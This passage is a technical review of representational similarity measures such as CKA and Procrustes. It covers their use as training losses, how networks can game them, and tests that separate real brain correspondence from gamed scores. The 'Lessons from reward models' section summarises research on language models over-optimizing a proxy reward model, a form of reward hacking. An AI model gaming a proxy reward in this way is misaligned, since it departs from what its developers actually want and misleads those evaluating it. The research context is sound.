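The benefit might also have a more general cause. In a deep plain network, responses to different inputs can become almost identical after many layers, which makes training hard. Standard CKA on small batches rewards a student for spreading its responses over many directions, so it could counteract this problem whatever the guide's architecture. A shuffled control, in which the guide and student receive different images, would help separate the two explanations.

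The student gains the benefit of guidance early in training. Subramaniam and colleagues removed the guide from the deep fully connected network after 150 training steps, and the network still did not overfit as it had without guidance. By then it had seen 38,400 images, about 3% of ImageNet. This suggests that the guide moves the student's weights to a better starting point. The student had little time to copy the guide's function in detail.

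To test whether students resemble their guides in behavior, Subramaniam and colleagues measured error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two networks agree here when both are right or both are wrong, and the expected agreement is how often this would happen if their errors were independent. If the networks have accuracies of 80% and 70%, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. An observed agreement of 0.81 then gives a κ of 0.5.

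Subramaniam and colleagues guided one fully connected network with a ResNet-18 and another with a vision transformer. The error consistency between the two students was the same as between the two guides. They conclude that each student became more like its guide, but this evidence is indirect, because two students can overlap in their errors as much as two guides do and still make different errors from the guides.

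A lower similarity loss did not reliably mean a better student. A recurrent network learning to predict text matched an untrained transformer teacher more quickly than a trained one. But its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 69.2 to only 59.6 with the untrained teacher, compared with 40.0 with the trained one. A ResNet-50 without skip connections also matched its untrained teacher more closely than its trained one, but the untrained teacher did not help it.

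### Why a matched layer can leave the function open

The two-layer linear networks that Braun and colleagues analyzed make it possible to calculate what a matched layer guarantees. Such a network computes

output = W₂W₁x

and its hidden responses are W₁x. A loss on the hidden layer affects only W₁. Suppose a student matches all of A's responses exactly, but its output reads the size unit while the teacher's reads the animal–vehicle unit. The teacher sorts the cat and horse from the bicycle and truck, and the student sorts the cat and bicycle from the horse and truck. Their hidden layers are identical, yet they agree on only two of the four items.

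A student can also match the teacher's function while having a low similarity score. If the student's size unit is ten times as strong as the teacher's but its next layer compensates, the outputs stay the same although CKA is only 0.28. A similarity loss would then change a student that already does everything the teacher does. Wide image networks showed a similar effect in practice when they took on a thin network's CKA map while keeping most of their accuracy.

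The link between representation and function is closer in the networks with the smallest possible hidden responses and output weights, for which RSA was a reliable guide to function. The formulas of Braun and colleagues imply that the hidden similarity table of these networks is the matrix square root of their output similarity table. Two such networks with the same hidden table must therefore have the same output table, so their outputs are similar for the same pairs of inputs.

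Even matching the table of similarities between outputs doesn't guarantee the same answers, because rotating or reordering the outputs leaves the table unchanged. One network could output "cat" whenever the other outputs "truck". Klabunde and colleagues warn against using representational metrics on outputs for a similar reason. A metric that ignores the order of units gives a perfect score to two networks that are completely certain of different classes. A student therefore needs to be trained on the correct labels or the teacher's outputs, as well as with a similarity loss.

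Matching on one dataset is also little evidence of how the student will perform on shifted data. Braun and colleagues looked for networks that solve one task perfectly with the lowest possible error on a second dataset. They found that these networks differ from others only in how they treat input directions that never occur in the first dataset. As with the pixel that is always black, the hidden responses to the first dataset don't depend on those directions, so even a perfect match on that dataset gives no information about the error on the second.

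### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher takes the early layers of a front network f and the late layers of an end network g, and joins them with a small trainable layer T:

stitched output = g_late(T(f_early(x)))

T is usually an affine map, and only T is trained. If the stitched network performs about as well as g, the researcher concludes that f's representation contains the information g's late layers use, in a form that an affine map can translate.

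Stitching can be applied to distillation by feeding the output of the student's early layers through a transformation T into the teacher's late layers. If CKA between the two joined layers were exactly 1, T could undo the rotation, scaling and shift between them, and the stitched network would give exactly the teacher's answers on the matched inputs. The student's own late layers might still do something else. Stitching can therefore distinguish a student that failed to inherit the representation from one that inherited it but didn't learn to use it.

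*Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (Kalb and Beyerer, 2022) describes networks that became much worse at recognizing old objects even though their representations largely survived. Kalb and Beyerer trained a network to label the pixels of photographs with 15 kinds of object, and then trained it on five new kinds, using two methods that limited changes to weights that mattered for the old objects. The resulting networks scored only about 28 and 31 on the old classes, compared with 56 for a network trained on all the classes at once. When Kalb and Beyerer fed the encoder's responses into the late layers of the original network, without any translation layer, the score was still about 90% of its original value. The retrained network's own late layers, however, assigned old objects to the background or to new classes.

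Stitching can also make networks look more alike than they are. Several research groups had reported that independently trained networks stitch together well, and some concluded that such networks learn compatible representations. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) describes 2025 work by Smith and colleagues that casts doubt on this conclusion. They stitched together networks that had learned to solve the same task from different visual cues, and the stitched networks still performed well.

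The reason is that researchers usually train T by rewarding correct labels. Suppose every cat in the training photographs has a red border and every truck a blue one. The front network uses only the border, and the end network uses only the object. T only has to map the front network's representation of a red border to one that the end network's late layers classify as a cat, and do the same for blue borders and trucks. The stitched network then classifies every photograph correctly, although the two networks use different information.

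Training T to reproduce the end network's internal responses is stricter:

direct matching loss = ‖T(f_early(x)) − g_early(x)‖

Athanasiadis and colleagues consider this too strict in another way, because it also penalizes differences that the late layers ignore. It doesn't solve the border problem either, because if each border color always appears with the same object, T can translate "red" into the end network's typical response to a cat.

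Their solution is to train T on artificial images. For each photograph, a program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the front network responds almost exactly as it did to the photograph. For a front network that detects borders, the result might be noise with a red border, which the end network doesn't classify as a cat. T learns to reproduce the end network's answers to these images, and the researcher then tests the stitched network on ordinary photographs. If both networks rely on the same information, both respond to the artificial images as they do to the originals, and T learns the right translation. If they don't, T learns to turn "red" into the end network's answer to noise, and the stitched network fails on real cats.

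With this method, networks that relied on different cues no longer appeared functionally similar. Athanasiadis and colleagues also compared ordinary image networks with networks trained to resist adversarial attacks and found them less alike than earlier stitching experiments had suggested.

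## Which similarity loss makes the safest regularizer, and how hard should it be pushed?

A regularizer is a term added to the main task loss to steer a network toward one kind of solution. To use a similarity score as a regularizer, a researcher must choose a metric and a weight λ. The evidence favors Procrustes distance with a small λ as a default, but that evidence comes from several different settings, and the best choice also depends on the target.

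### What each loss rewards

| Loss | Left free at a perfect score | Most weight on | Cost per step | In small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − CKA | rotation, overall scale | large components, by squared variance | matrix products | score starts too high unless debiased |
| Procrustes, after scaling | rotation, overall scale | large components, by variance | singular values as well | biased, with no exact correction |
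| 1 − RSA (Pearson) | also a constant added to every distance | large differences between stimuli | all pairwise distances | averages zero for shuffled stimuli, but noisy |
| 1 − ridge regression score | also extra features in the network | large components of the target | a new linear fit | needs held-out stimuli in each batch |

With a few hundred stimuli per batch, all four losses usually take little compute compared with running the network. Procrustes needs some care because its gradient changes abruptly where a singular value reaches zero.

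The weighting matters less as the score approaches 1. Yamins and Nayebi proved that a CKA close enough to 1 guarantees a small Procrustes mismatch and a good ridge prediction, but the score may have to be extremely close. If a target has components with variances 80, 10, 5, 4 and 1, a network that replaces the last component with noise still has a CKA of 0.9998, while its normalized Bures similarity (NBS), the score related to Procrustes distance, is 0.99.

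*Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) compared several losses by adjusting random student responses to match a teacher with nearly orthogonal features. Procrustes distance and a plain distance between similarity matrices reproduced this structure best, and CKA fell short. CKA can still be a useful loss, though. In *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025), a CKA loss for training image generators beat three older distillation losses, including direct feature matching, but the comparison did not include Procrustes.

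Small batches are a separate problem because they can give a biased estimate of the loss. Averaging over more batches doesn't remove this bias, so training minimizes a different quantity from the intended one. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, so debiased CKA reduces the bias but doesn't remove it completely.

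They studied an alternative that does have one:

CKD² = average squared difference between matching entries of K and L

Here K and L are the centered similarity tables, each divided by its system's number of units. The estimator leaves out every term that compares a stimulus or a neuron with itself. With M stimuli and N₁ and N₂ units, the bound on its variance shrinks with 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂. For 64 images, 2,048 network units and 168 recording sites, this sum is 0.022, and the images contribute 0.016 of it. A larger batch would therefore help more than additional recording sites.

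Xiong and colleagues propose CKD for measurement. As a loss, it would give more weight to large components, as CKA does. If a network can freely change the overall scale of its responses, the lowest CKD² it can reach is proportional to 1 − CKA².

### The comparison with behavior

Procrustes also did well in a comparison of ordinary networks. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) examined 19 vision models, most trained on ImageNet and a few with random weights. On each of 20 image datasets, they fitted linear classifiers to the models' responses and measured how similar the models' predictions and errors were. They then correlated these behavioral similarities with the scores from eight representational metrics.

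| Metric | Average correlation with behavioral similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Bo and colleagues attribute regression's weak result to its flexibility. For example, regression gave high similarity scores to pairs of trained and untrained networks, even though the two behave very differently.

CKA's good result, a correlation of 0.66, comes from networks that nobody had trained to raise their CKA with one another. They were similar mostly because they had learned related tasks, which also makes behavior similar. Gradient descent can easily produce a high CKA without copying the information that matters, so the correlation may not hold for networks trained to raise CKA, as extremal Goodhart predicts.

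The comparison also favors metrics of overall geometry. Behavior here means the output of linear classifiers fitted to the same responses, and Harvey and colleagues showed that CKA and some related metrics measure the average agreement between linear readouts. The contrast between trained and untrained networks probably favors these metrics too. Procrustes separated the two groups by 3.73 standard deviations on average, and regression by only 0.55. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully explore finer differences, such as those between random initializations.

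Cloos and colleagues optimized the similarity scores directly, so their experiments are more relevant to choosing a loss. Their results also favor Procrustes over CKA and regression.

### When gaming the metric becomes worthwhile

Suppose training can lead to three solutions. The first two do the task equally well, but the first has more in common with the target. The third raises CKA by moving the representations of a group of stimuli far from the others, which slightly reduces task performance.

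| Solution | Task loss | CKA | Total loss, λ = 0.1 | Total loss, λ = 0.24 | Total loss, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares many features | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.530 | 0.572 | 0.80 |
| Shares few features | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.560 | 0.644 | 1.10 |
| Games the metric | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.565 | 0.572 | 0.61 |

Any positive λ favors the first solution over the second. This is how a regularizer should work, choosing among solutions that the task already allows. The third solution has the lowest total loss when

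0.56 + 0.05λ < 0.50 + 0.30λ

which means λ > 0.24. In general, the threshold is the extra task loss from gaming divided by the extra similarity it brings.

A small λ protects the network only if gaming the metric raises the task loss. If the third solution's task loss were 0.501, the threshold would be 0.004. Davari and colleagues raised the CKA between a network's layers with almost no loss of accuracy, so real thresholds may be low. A stricter metric raises the threshold. If the third solution increased NBS only from 0.70 to 0.75, the threshold would be 1.2, and if it lowered NBS, it would never have the lowest total loss.

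The balance also shifts during training. With 1,000 classes, the usual classification loss starts near 6.9, while 1 − CKA can't exceed 1. *Rethinking Centered Kernel Alignment in Knowledge Distillation* (2024) points out that the classification loss therefore dominates at first, so the student doesn't have to match very complex representations too early. As the classification loss falls, the similarity loss gains influence if λ is fixed. Federer and colleagues avoided this by scaling the similarity loss to a fixed fraction of the classification loss.

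Researchers need several runs at each λ to choose its value well. In the EEG experiment by Notaro and colleagues, the random seed accounted for 57–69% of the variance in the representational measures, so a sweep with one run per λ would have mostly measured differences between seeds.

### How harmful can the errors become?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat a measure as the goal plus an error, and calculate how the goal changes as the cutoff for selecting candidates by that measure rises. The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. These are extremely rare in a normal distribution, but in a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law, they are common enough to largely determine which candidates rank highest.

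| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Exponential | The goal improves, then stays level |
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps improving, and its correlation with the measure fades very slowly |
| Bounded | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The measure remains a very good guide |

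If the error follows a power law, even a high correlation gives little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that at a correlation of 0.99, keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.9, the limit is about half. Their formula for this limit, √(1/ρ² − 1), gives more than 100% at 0.70, the correlation Bo and colleagues reported between Procrustes and behavior. The formula is only an approximation for small errors, and Bo and colleagues compared pairs of models rather than ranking models by quality. Still, a correlation of 0.70 clearly isn't high enough to make strong optimization safe if the errors are heavy-tailed.

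These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops this assumption. If the error and the goal are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, optimization still improves the goal. In an example with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is low, optimization drives the goal to its minimum.

CKA can't exceed 1, so a large positive error is possible only if the network is very poor at what CKA was supposed to track. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the same point about any measure without a long upper tail. We would need to know how often networks with a CKA near 1 are this poor. The optimized matrices and redrawn CKA maps show that misleading scores are possible, but those experiments didn't measure how common they are.

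Training many networks to different scores and recording how their behavior changes as the score rises would be more useful than examining the tail of the score. The tail can't show which loss is safest or how strongly to apply it, because replacing CKA with −log(1 − CKA) gives the score a long upper tail without changing the ranking of any two networks.

### Lessons from reward models

The closest precedent comes from language models. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when this optimization goes too far. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its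 choices, then optimized answers to score highly on a proxy while tracking the large model's score.

The large model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. When Gao and colleagues generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the large model's score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the answers' probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The score peaks at d = α/2β. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. A penalty on KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping early.

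Such a penalty isn't always enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward error is heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward under the penalty without becoming more useful than the original. The reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed error, but the error in similarity scores would have to be measured separately.

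Similarity losses may show the same rise and fall as λ or training time increases, but they differ from reward models in two ways. A reward model learns from examples of what people want, so more data can correct its mistakes, whereas CKA is a fixed formula, and more stimuli won't make it give small components more weight. Gao and colleagues could use the large model to find the peak, but nobody has an equivalent way to measure whether a network works like a brain.

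The curve may also have a different shape near the maximum, with the greatest danger at scores that are high but below 1. A CKA of exactly 1 guarantees that the responses are identical up to rotation and scale on the stimuli used, but a high reward gives no such guarantee. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that as its measure of representational similarity approached 1, high functional similarity became almost certain.

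### Reshaping the variance

Researchers can also change a network's geometry without giving it a target representation. Kostousov and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 that learned from unlabeled ImageNet photographs. In many networks, the variance of the ith principal component is roughly proportional to i^(−α), so a larger α concentrates variance in fewer components. They estimated α from components 5 to 15 of one layer and, after the first 10 of 200 passes through the data, added the loss

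λ × |α − target α|

Training used no brain data. Afterwards, they used ridge regression to predict macaque IT recordings from the network (forward predictivity, F) and the network's units from the recordings (reverse predictivity, R). They combined the two scores as 2FR/(F + R), which is low if either score is low.

In the models with the highest α, reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29%, and the combined score rose from about 20% to 31%, a relative improvement of 55%. Forward predictivity fell by an amount that depended more on λ than on the α the network reached.

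The forward score seems to fall substantially in Kostousov and colleagues' own figures, though they call the fall modest. Their earlier combined score of 20% and reverse score of 12% imply a forward score of 60%, while the later figures imply about 33%. Rounding makes the first estimate uncertain, but it would still be at least about 44%.

The gain in reverse predictivity may also come from a drop in effective dimensionality, which fell as α rose. A network with less varied responses leaves less for the recordings to predict. If every unit copied a single signal that the brain also carries, reverse predictivity would be nearly perfect. The gain therefore doesn't show that the network acquired more of the brain's features.

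Two other results count against copying the brain's variance spectrum. The combined score kept improving beyond an α of about 1, the value earlier work reported for visual cortex. When the penalty kept networks near their original α, they had lower reverse predictivity than the network without a penalty, so the penalty itself did some harm. The experiment covered one architecture, one layer and one set of recordings.

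### Making a similarity loss harder to game

A gentler way to reweight components is to change only the score calculation, by taking the square root of each component's variance in both systems before computing CKA. Variances of 80, 10, 5 and 5 become about 8.9, 3.2, 2.2 and 2.2. CKA then squares these values, so the components count in proportion to their original variances, as they do in NBS. Making all the variances equal would go too far, because it would turn CKA into a form of CCA, which gives noise as much weight as signal and had the lowest correlation with behavior in the table from Bo and colleagues.

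Combining metrics can help if they have different weaknesses. In the example with three solutions, suppose the gamed solution has a CKA of 0.95 but an NBS of 0.60, while the first solution scores 0.70 on both. Averaging the metrics gives the gamed solution 0.775, so it is still chosen once λ exceeds 0.8. If the loss uses the lower of the two scores instead, the gamed solution gets 0.60 and can't be chosen at any λ.

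*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* found that a fusion of several metrics recovered known groups of models and brain areas better than any single metric. This result is about measurement and doesn't show that the fusion would remain reliable as a training objective. Adding CKA to a Procrustes loss would probably contribute little, since a high Procrustes score usually comes with a high CKA. Cross-validated regression or single-unit matching would add a more independent constraint.

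The choice of batches matters too, because no combination of metrics can detect a difference that the stimuli don't reveal. A batch with 16 images from each of 16 classes contains 1,920 same-class pairs, compared with about 33 in a random ImageNet batch of that size. Adding single-class batches would help more, because the network couldn't raise its score on them just by separating broad categories.

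Differences between animals suggest when to stop increasing a network's similarity to one animal's brain. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) corrected CKA for the small number of recorded neurons as well as the number of stimuli. The correction matters because ordinary CKA came out too low even between two groups of electrodes in the same brain region. The corrected score between monkeys was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. If a network's corrected CKA with one monkey's IT cortex rises well above 0.3, the network is probably learning that animal's peculiarities.

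Stopping early with CKA may leave small components unmatched, because the optimizer matches them last. Another option is to remove the similarity loss partway through and continue training on the task, which worked about as well for Federer and colleagues as keeping it on. In the three-solution example, the gamed solution has a higher task loss than the other two, so training without the similarity loss can move the network away from it. If gaming had not raised the task loss, further training on the task would not undo it.

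## How can a real correspondence be told from a gamed score?

Suppose a laboratory adds a CKA loss to a network's training, and the network's CKA with a visual area of a monkey's brain rises from, say, 0.4 to 0.7. The network may have acquired features that the area uses. It may also have moved its representations of one group of images away from the rest, picked up a property of the pixels that varies with the recordings, or learned that monkey's peculiarities. Any of these could produce a CKA of 0.7, so the laboratory needs tests that distinguish between them.

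| Test | Failure it detects | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A second metric, absent from the loss | Gains limited to what the first metric weights heavily | Shortcuts that raise both metrics |
| Images of a different kind | Memorized images and confounds in the training set | Confounds that the new images share |
| New animals and recording methods | One animal's peculiarities, or artifacts of one method | Confounds in the images |
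| Shuffled, random or pixel targets in the same loss | Gains that don't depend on brain data | Substitutes that nobody tried |
| Recovery of each component | Missing small components | Extra features in the network |
| Reliability ceiling beside raw agreement | A gap that narrows because the ceiling fell | Agreement that the alignment created |
| Model metamers | Differences that people notice and the network ignores | Differences that affect the network but not people |
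| Controversial stimuli | Departures from human judgment by one of two networks | Faults that both networks share |
| Perturbing matched dimensions | Matched dimensions that the network doesn't use | Whether the brain uses them in the same way |

### A different metric

The second metric should have a different invariance class from the metric in the loss, or at least be stricter. For a network trained with CKA, Procrustes distance is usually stricter. Notaro and colleagues point out that the invariance class depends on the whole measurement, including the final statistic, such as a rank correlation between RDMs.

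Another option is to check the pattern of alignment across brain regions, which Höfling and colleagues measured, because a CKA loss for one area doesn't reward a realistic pattern of scores across the others. They argue that such extra criteria matter most when scores are low, because there are many more ways to match a brain poorly than to match it well.

### New images, animals and recordings

Testing a model on a different kind of image is stricter than testing it on held-out photographs, which usually share the training set's confounds. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (2024) found that network-based models of visual cortex predicted responses well only for the kind of images used to fit them, and that simple changes to the images made the predictions fail.

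In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026) scanned eight people while they viewed 284 synthetic images, including noise, gratings and single words. The same people had already viewed thousands of photographs for the Natural Scenes Dataset. Regressions fitted to the photograph data predicted responses to the synthetic images less well than responses to photographs, even after correction for noise.

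The synthetic images also separated models that had looked alike. On photographs, AlexNet predicted early visual areas better and a vision transformer predicted later ones better, but they differed by at most 10 percentage points of explainable variance. On synthetic images, the transformer predicted both early and later areas better, by up to 25 points. Similarly, *Probing Multimodal Fusion in the Brain* (2025) found that the ranking of a linear and an attention-based model reversed between familiar and unfamiliar stimuli.

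A new recording session can lower the score even if the images are of the same kind. When Gifford and colleagues trained and tested on photographs from separate sessions, the score on photographs fell by 6.5 points on average, so part of the original fit was specific to the session. The score on synthetic images hardly changed.

A low regression score on new images could mean that either the network's features or the fitted map failed to generalize. CKA has no fitted map, so the laboratory in the example can compute it directly on the new images.

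Whether similarity to the brain goes with robust behavior also depends on the images used to measure similarity. Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, compared 70 ImageNet-trained models with human brain scans. They measured effective robustness, or how much better a model does on unfamiliar images than its ordinary accuracy would suggest. For early visual areas, models that matched the brain more closely were more robust to changes in texture, whether people had viewed natural or synthetic images. For V4 and inferior temporal cortex, the link appeared only when people had viewed synthetic images, so a high score for these areas on natural photographs is weak evidence of robustness. These are correlations across models, and they don't show that training a network to raise its score would make it more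 robust.

### Substitute targets and ceilings

To test whether the brain data caused the gain, researchers can retrain the network with the same loss but replace the brain target with a shuffled, random or pixel-based one, as in the experiments with mouse and monkey recordings. Each substitute tests only one alternative, so if a pixel target doesn't produce the gain, a target from another object-recognition network still might.

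Researchers often correct a raw score for noise, and this correction can hide what changed. The usual formula, which Feather and colleagues recommend for their animal-to-animal standard, is

corrected score = raw score / √(reliability of the model's predictions × reliability of the recordings)

If the raw score is 0.42 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the corrected score is 0.70. If the second reliability falls to 0.3 and the raw score stays the same, the corrected score rises to 0.81. Researchers should therefore report the raw score, the reliabilities and the similarity between animals together.

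Even a complete report can't show whether an alignment method found shared structure or created it. In one test on Notaro and colleagues' artificial subjects, flexible alignment pushed measured agreement far above its true value. In another, where the true agreement was 1.00, the same method made the measurement more accurate, raising it from 0.69 to 0.95. Someone who didn't know the true values couldn't tell which increase was accurate.

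### Recovery of each component

Two networks can predict a brain area equally well while matching different parts of its responses. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, developed a way to see which parts a network matches, using repeated scans of eight people viewing 515 photographs:

1. Split the repeated scans of each image into two halves and predict one half from the other. The response dimensions that these predictions recover consistently are the reproducible ones.
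2. Predict the same person's responses from a network and find the directions Q that the predictions span.
3. For each reproducible dimension u, compute the coverage ‖Qᵀu‖². It is 1 if u lies entirely within the span of the predictions and 0 if it is at right angles to them.

Other people's brains had an average coverage of 0.96 for the most reproducible dimension and 0.87 for the first ten. Coverage often differed between networks with nearly equal prediction accuracy. Nakamura and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of the same network whose accuracy differed by at most 0.01. In 21 of 29 pairs, the trained version had higher coverage, by a margin larger than 90% of the differences between equally accurate human brains.

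The average coverage gives more weight to the most reproducible dimensions, and the first three had 89% of the total weight. A laboratory looking for missing small components should therefore inspect the dimensions individually, although single dimensions are less stable than the average. Coverage doesn't measure how accurately the network predicts each dimension or account for features that only the network has. Nakamura and colleagues tested the method only on areas up to V4.

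### Model metamers

A model metamer is an artificial image or sound that produces nearly the same responses in a network as a natural one. To make a metamer of a photograph, a researcher records a chosen layer's responses to the photograph, starts from random noise, and adjusts the pixels until the layer responds as it did to the photograph. Later layers receive only this layer's output, so they also respond similarly to both images, and the network gives both the same label.

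In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues asked people to sort such images into 16 categories. If a network discards only information that people also ignore when they recognize objects, people should recognize its metamers. Across ten vision networks, people's accuracy declined from early to late layers and was close to chance, about 6%, for the last layers. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise. For two speech networks, people had to identify a word from 793 options, and their accuracy also dropped sharply in late layers.

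Neither training without labels nor training that reduced the networks' reliance on texture solved the problem. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognizable, but in every network those from late layers remained harder to recognize than natural images or sounds. Other networks also usually failed to recognize the late-layer metamers of ordinary networks, which suggests that each network is insensitive to some differences that people and other networks detect.

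Three of the first five vision networks ranked first, second and fourth on a neural prediction benchmark at the time. Across 26 vision models, Brain-Score's neural scores did not significantly predict how recognizable the metamers were. A network's CKA could therefore rise from 0.4 to 0.7 while its metamers stayed as unrecognizable as before. That result would show that the network's invariances had not become more human-like, though it would not prove gaming.

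The metamer test detects only one kind of fault, in which a network ignores differences that people notice. A layer that merely copied the pixels would pass perfectly, because only the original photograph would produce the same responses. Adversarial attacks test for the opposite fault, in which changes that people barely notice alter the network's response. Human metamers are harder to find because nobody can run gradient descent on a brain, but *MAME* describes a search that uses human feedback instead.

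### Controversial stimuli

Ordinary test images often can't separate two accurate networks, because both give the right answer. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, generated images on which two models disagree and asked people to judge them. Suppose the aim is an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3. Its score is

min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

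where p is a model's probability that the image contains the digit. If A gives 0.90 for a 7 and 0.10 for a 3, and B gives 0.80 for a 3 and 0.15 for a 7, the score is 0.80. A program starts from noise and changes the pixels to raise this score, and Golan and colleagues required at least 0.75. People can't agree with both models, so their judgments count against at least one.

Thirty people rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. When the two models were ordinary classifiers, people usually saw no digit, which counted against both models. The model that best predicted people's ratings was generative, meaning it had learned what images of each digit look like. But on the ordinary digits alone, classifiers predicted the ratings better than this model did. In a second experiment, with seven models and small photographs, the model that predicted best on the full set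 was also not the best on natural images alone. No model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment.

In the CKA example, the laboratory could generate images on which the network disagrees with a copy trained without the similarity loss. If people side with the CKA-trained network more often, the similarity loss has made its behavior more human-like. The laboratory could repeat the test against a copy trained on pixel similarity to find out whether the brain recordings added anything. But people's judgments depend on their whole visual system, so neither this test nor metamers can show directly that a network matches one brain area.

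### Perturbing the matched dimensions

A network can contain dimensions that match the brain without using them. To check, researchers can remove or scramble the matched dimensions and measure the effect on the network's behavior. As a control, they can do the same to other dimensions with equal variance, because removing a lot of variance may harm a network regardless of what the removed dimensions represent.

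*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes a similar test on a simulated navigating agent. The researchers identified dimensions of the agent's network that correlated with its behavior. They then randomized either these dimensions or the remaining ones to see which change made navigation slower or less stable.

Researchers also need to test a different result from the one they used to choose the dimensions. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) picked out neurons that mattered for one task and disabled them during a different one, because an effect on the original task would have been trivial. Neither study chose dimensions for their match to a brain, but both designs would work for dimensions chosen that way. For example, the laboratory could use one set of images to choose the matched dimensions and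 another to test the effect of removing them.

### The example from start to finish

The table shows two ways the laboratory's tests could turn out. All the figures are invented. NBS is the score related to Procrustes distance.

| Measurement | Before training | After, correspondence | After, gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA on training photographs | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| CKA on new photographs, same monkey | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
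| CKA on synthetic images, new monkey | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| NBS on new photographs | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| CKA if the loss uses pixel similarity instead | – | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Reproducible dimensions recovered, out of ten | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Metamers that people recognize | 15% | 35% | 14% |
| Controversial images on which people side with the trained network | – | 70% | 49% |
| Extra accuracy lost without the matched dimensions | 4 points | 11 points | 1 point |

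Recordings from two monkeys have a CKA of 0.75 with each other on the photographs, so a score of 0.70 is not suspiciously high. Training the network doesn't change the recordings, so this reference value and the recordings' reliability are the same in every column.

In the gaming column, the network has moved photographs with bright skies away from the others, and the recordings happen to separate the same photographs. Brightness also varies with the responses on held-out photographs, the usual check, so the second row barely distinguishes gaming from correspondence. The gain disappears on synthetic images, where brightness no longer varies with the responses. Training on pixel similarity gives the network the same feature, which explains why it raises CKA almost as much as training on the recordings does. The network recovers only one more dimension than before, and later layers barely use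 it, so removing the matched dimensions does little harm.

Real results will often be mixed. If the results fit the correspondence column except that pixel similarity also raised CKA to 0.68, the network would still match the brain area, but the laboratory couldn't attribute the match to the recordings. If every result except the metamer result supported correspondence, the network would share the area's geometry on the tested images but be insensitive to differences that people notice.

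### What remains unsettled

No test in the table proves correspondence, and researchers have no agreed rule for combining the results. A network could pass every test and still rely on a confound that nobody thought to test. Researchers also can't check the tests against a real brain, because no brain's workings are fully known. Simulations help because the correct model is known, but in Avitan and Golan's simulations the best-fitting model was often the wrong one.

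Repeated use can also turn a held-out test into a new target. Even if no network trains on the test, researchers use its scores to choose which versions to publish or develop further, and the top scorer among many versions wins partly by luck. *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that one competition to predict brain responses to films limited each team to ten submissions on its out-of-distribution test. Such a limit slows selection within a competition, but later teams can still build on the winning designs. It is an open question how far reuse has already weakened brain benchmarks.

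Metamers and controversial stimuli are less likely to lose their value as tests through reuse, because a program generates new images for each network, but they could still become training targets. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues found that people's recognition of a network's metamers correlated strongly with recognition by other networks, so a laboratory could train a network to produce metamers that other networks recognize, without testing any people. The correlation might then break down, as it can for any proxy. Fresh recordings avoid this problem if the laboratory fixes the network and the analysis before scoring, but each set of recordings can be used this way only once.
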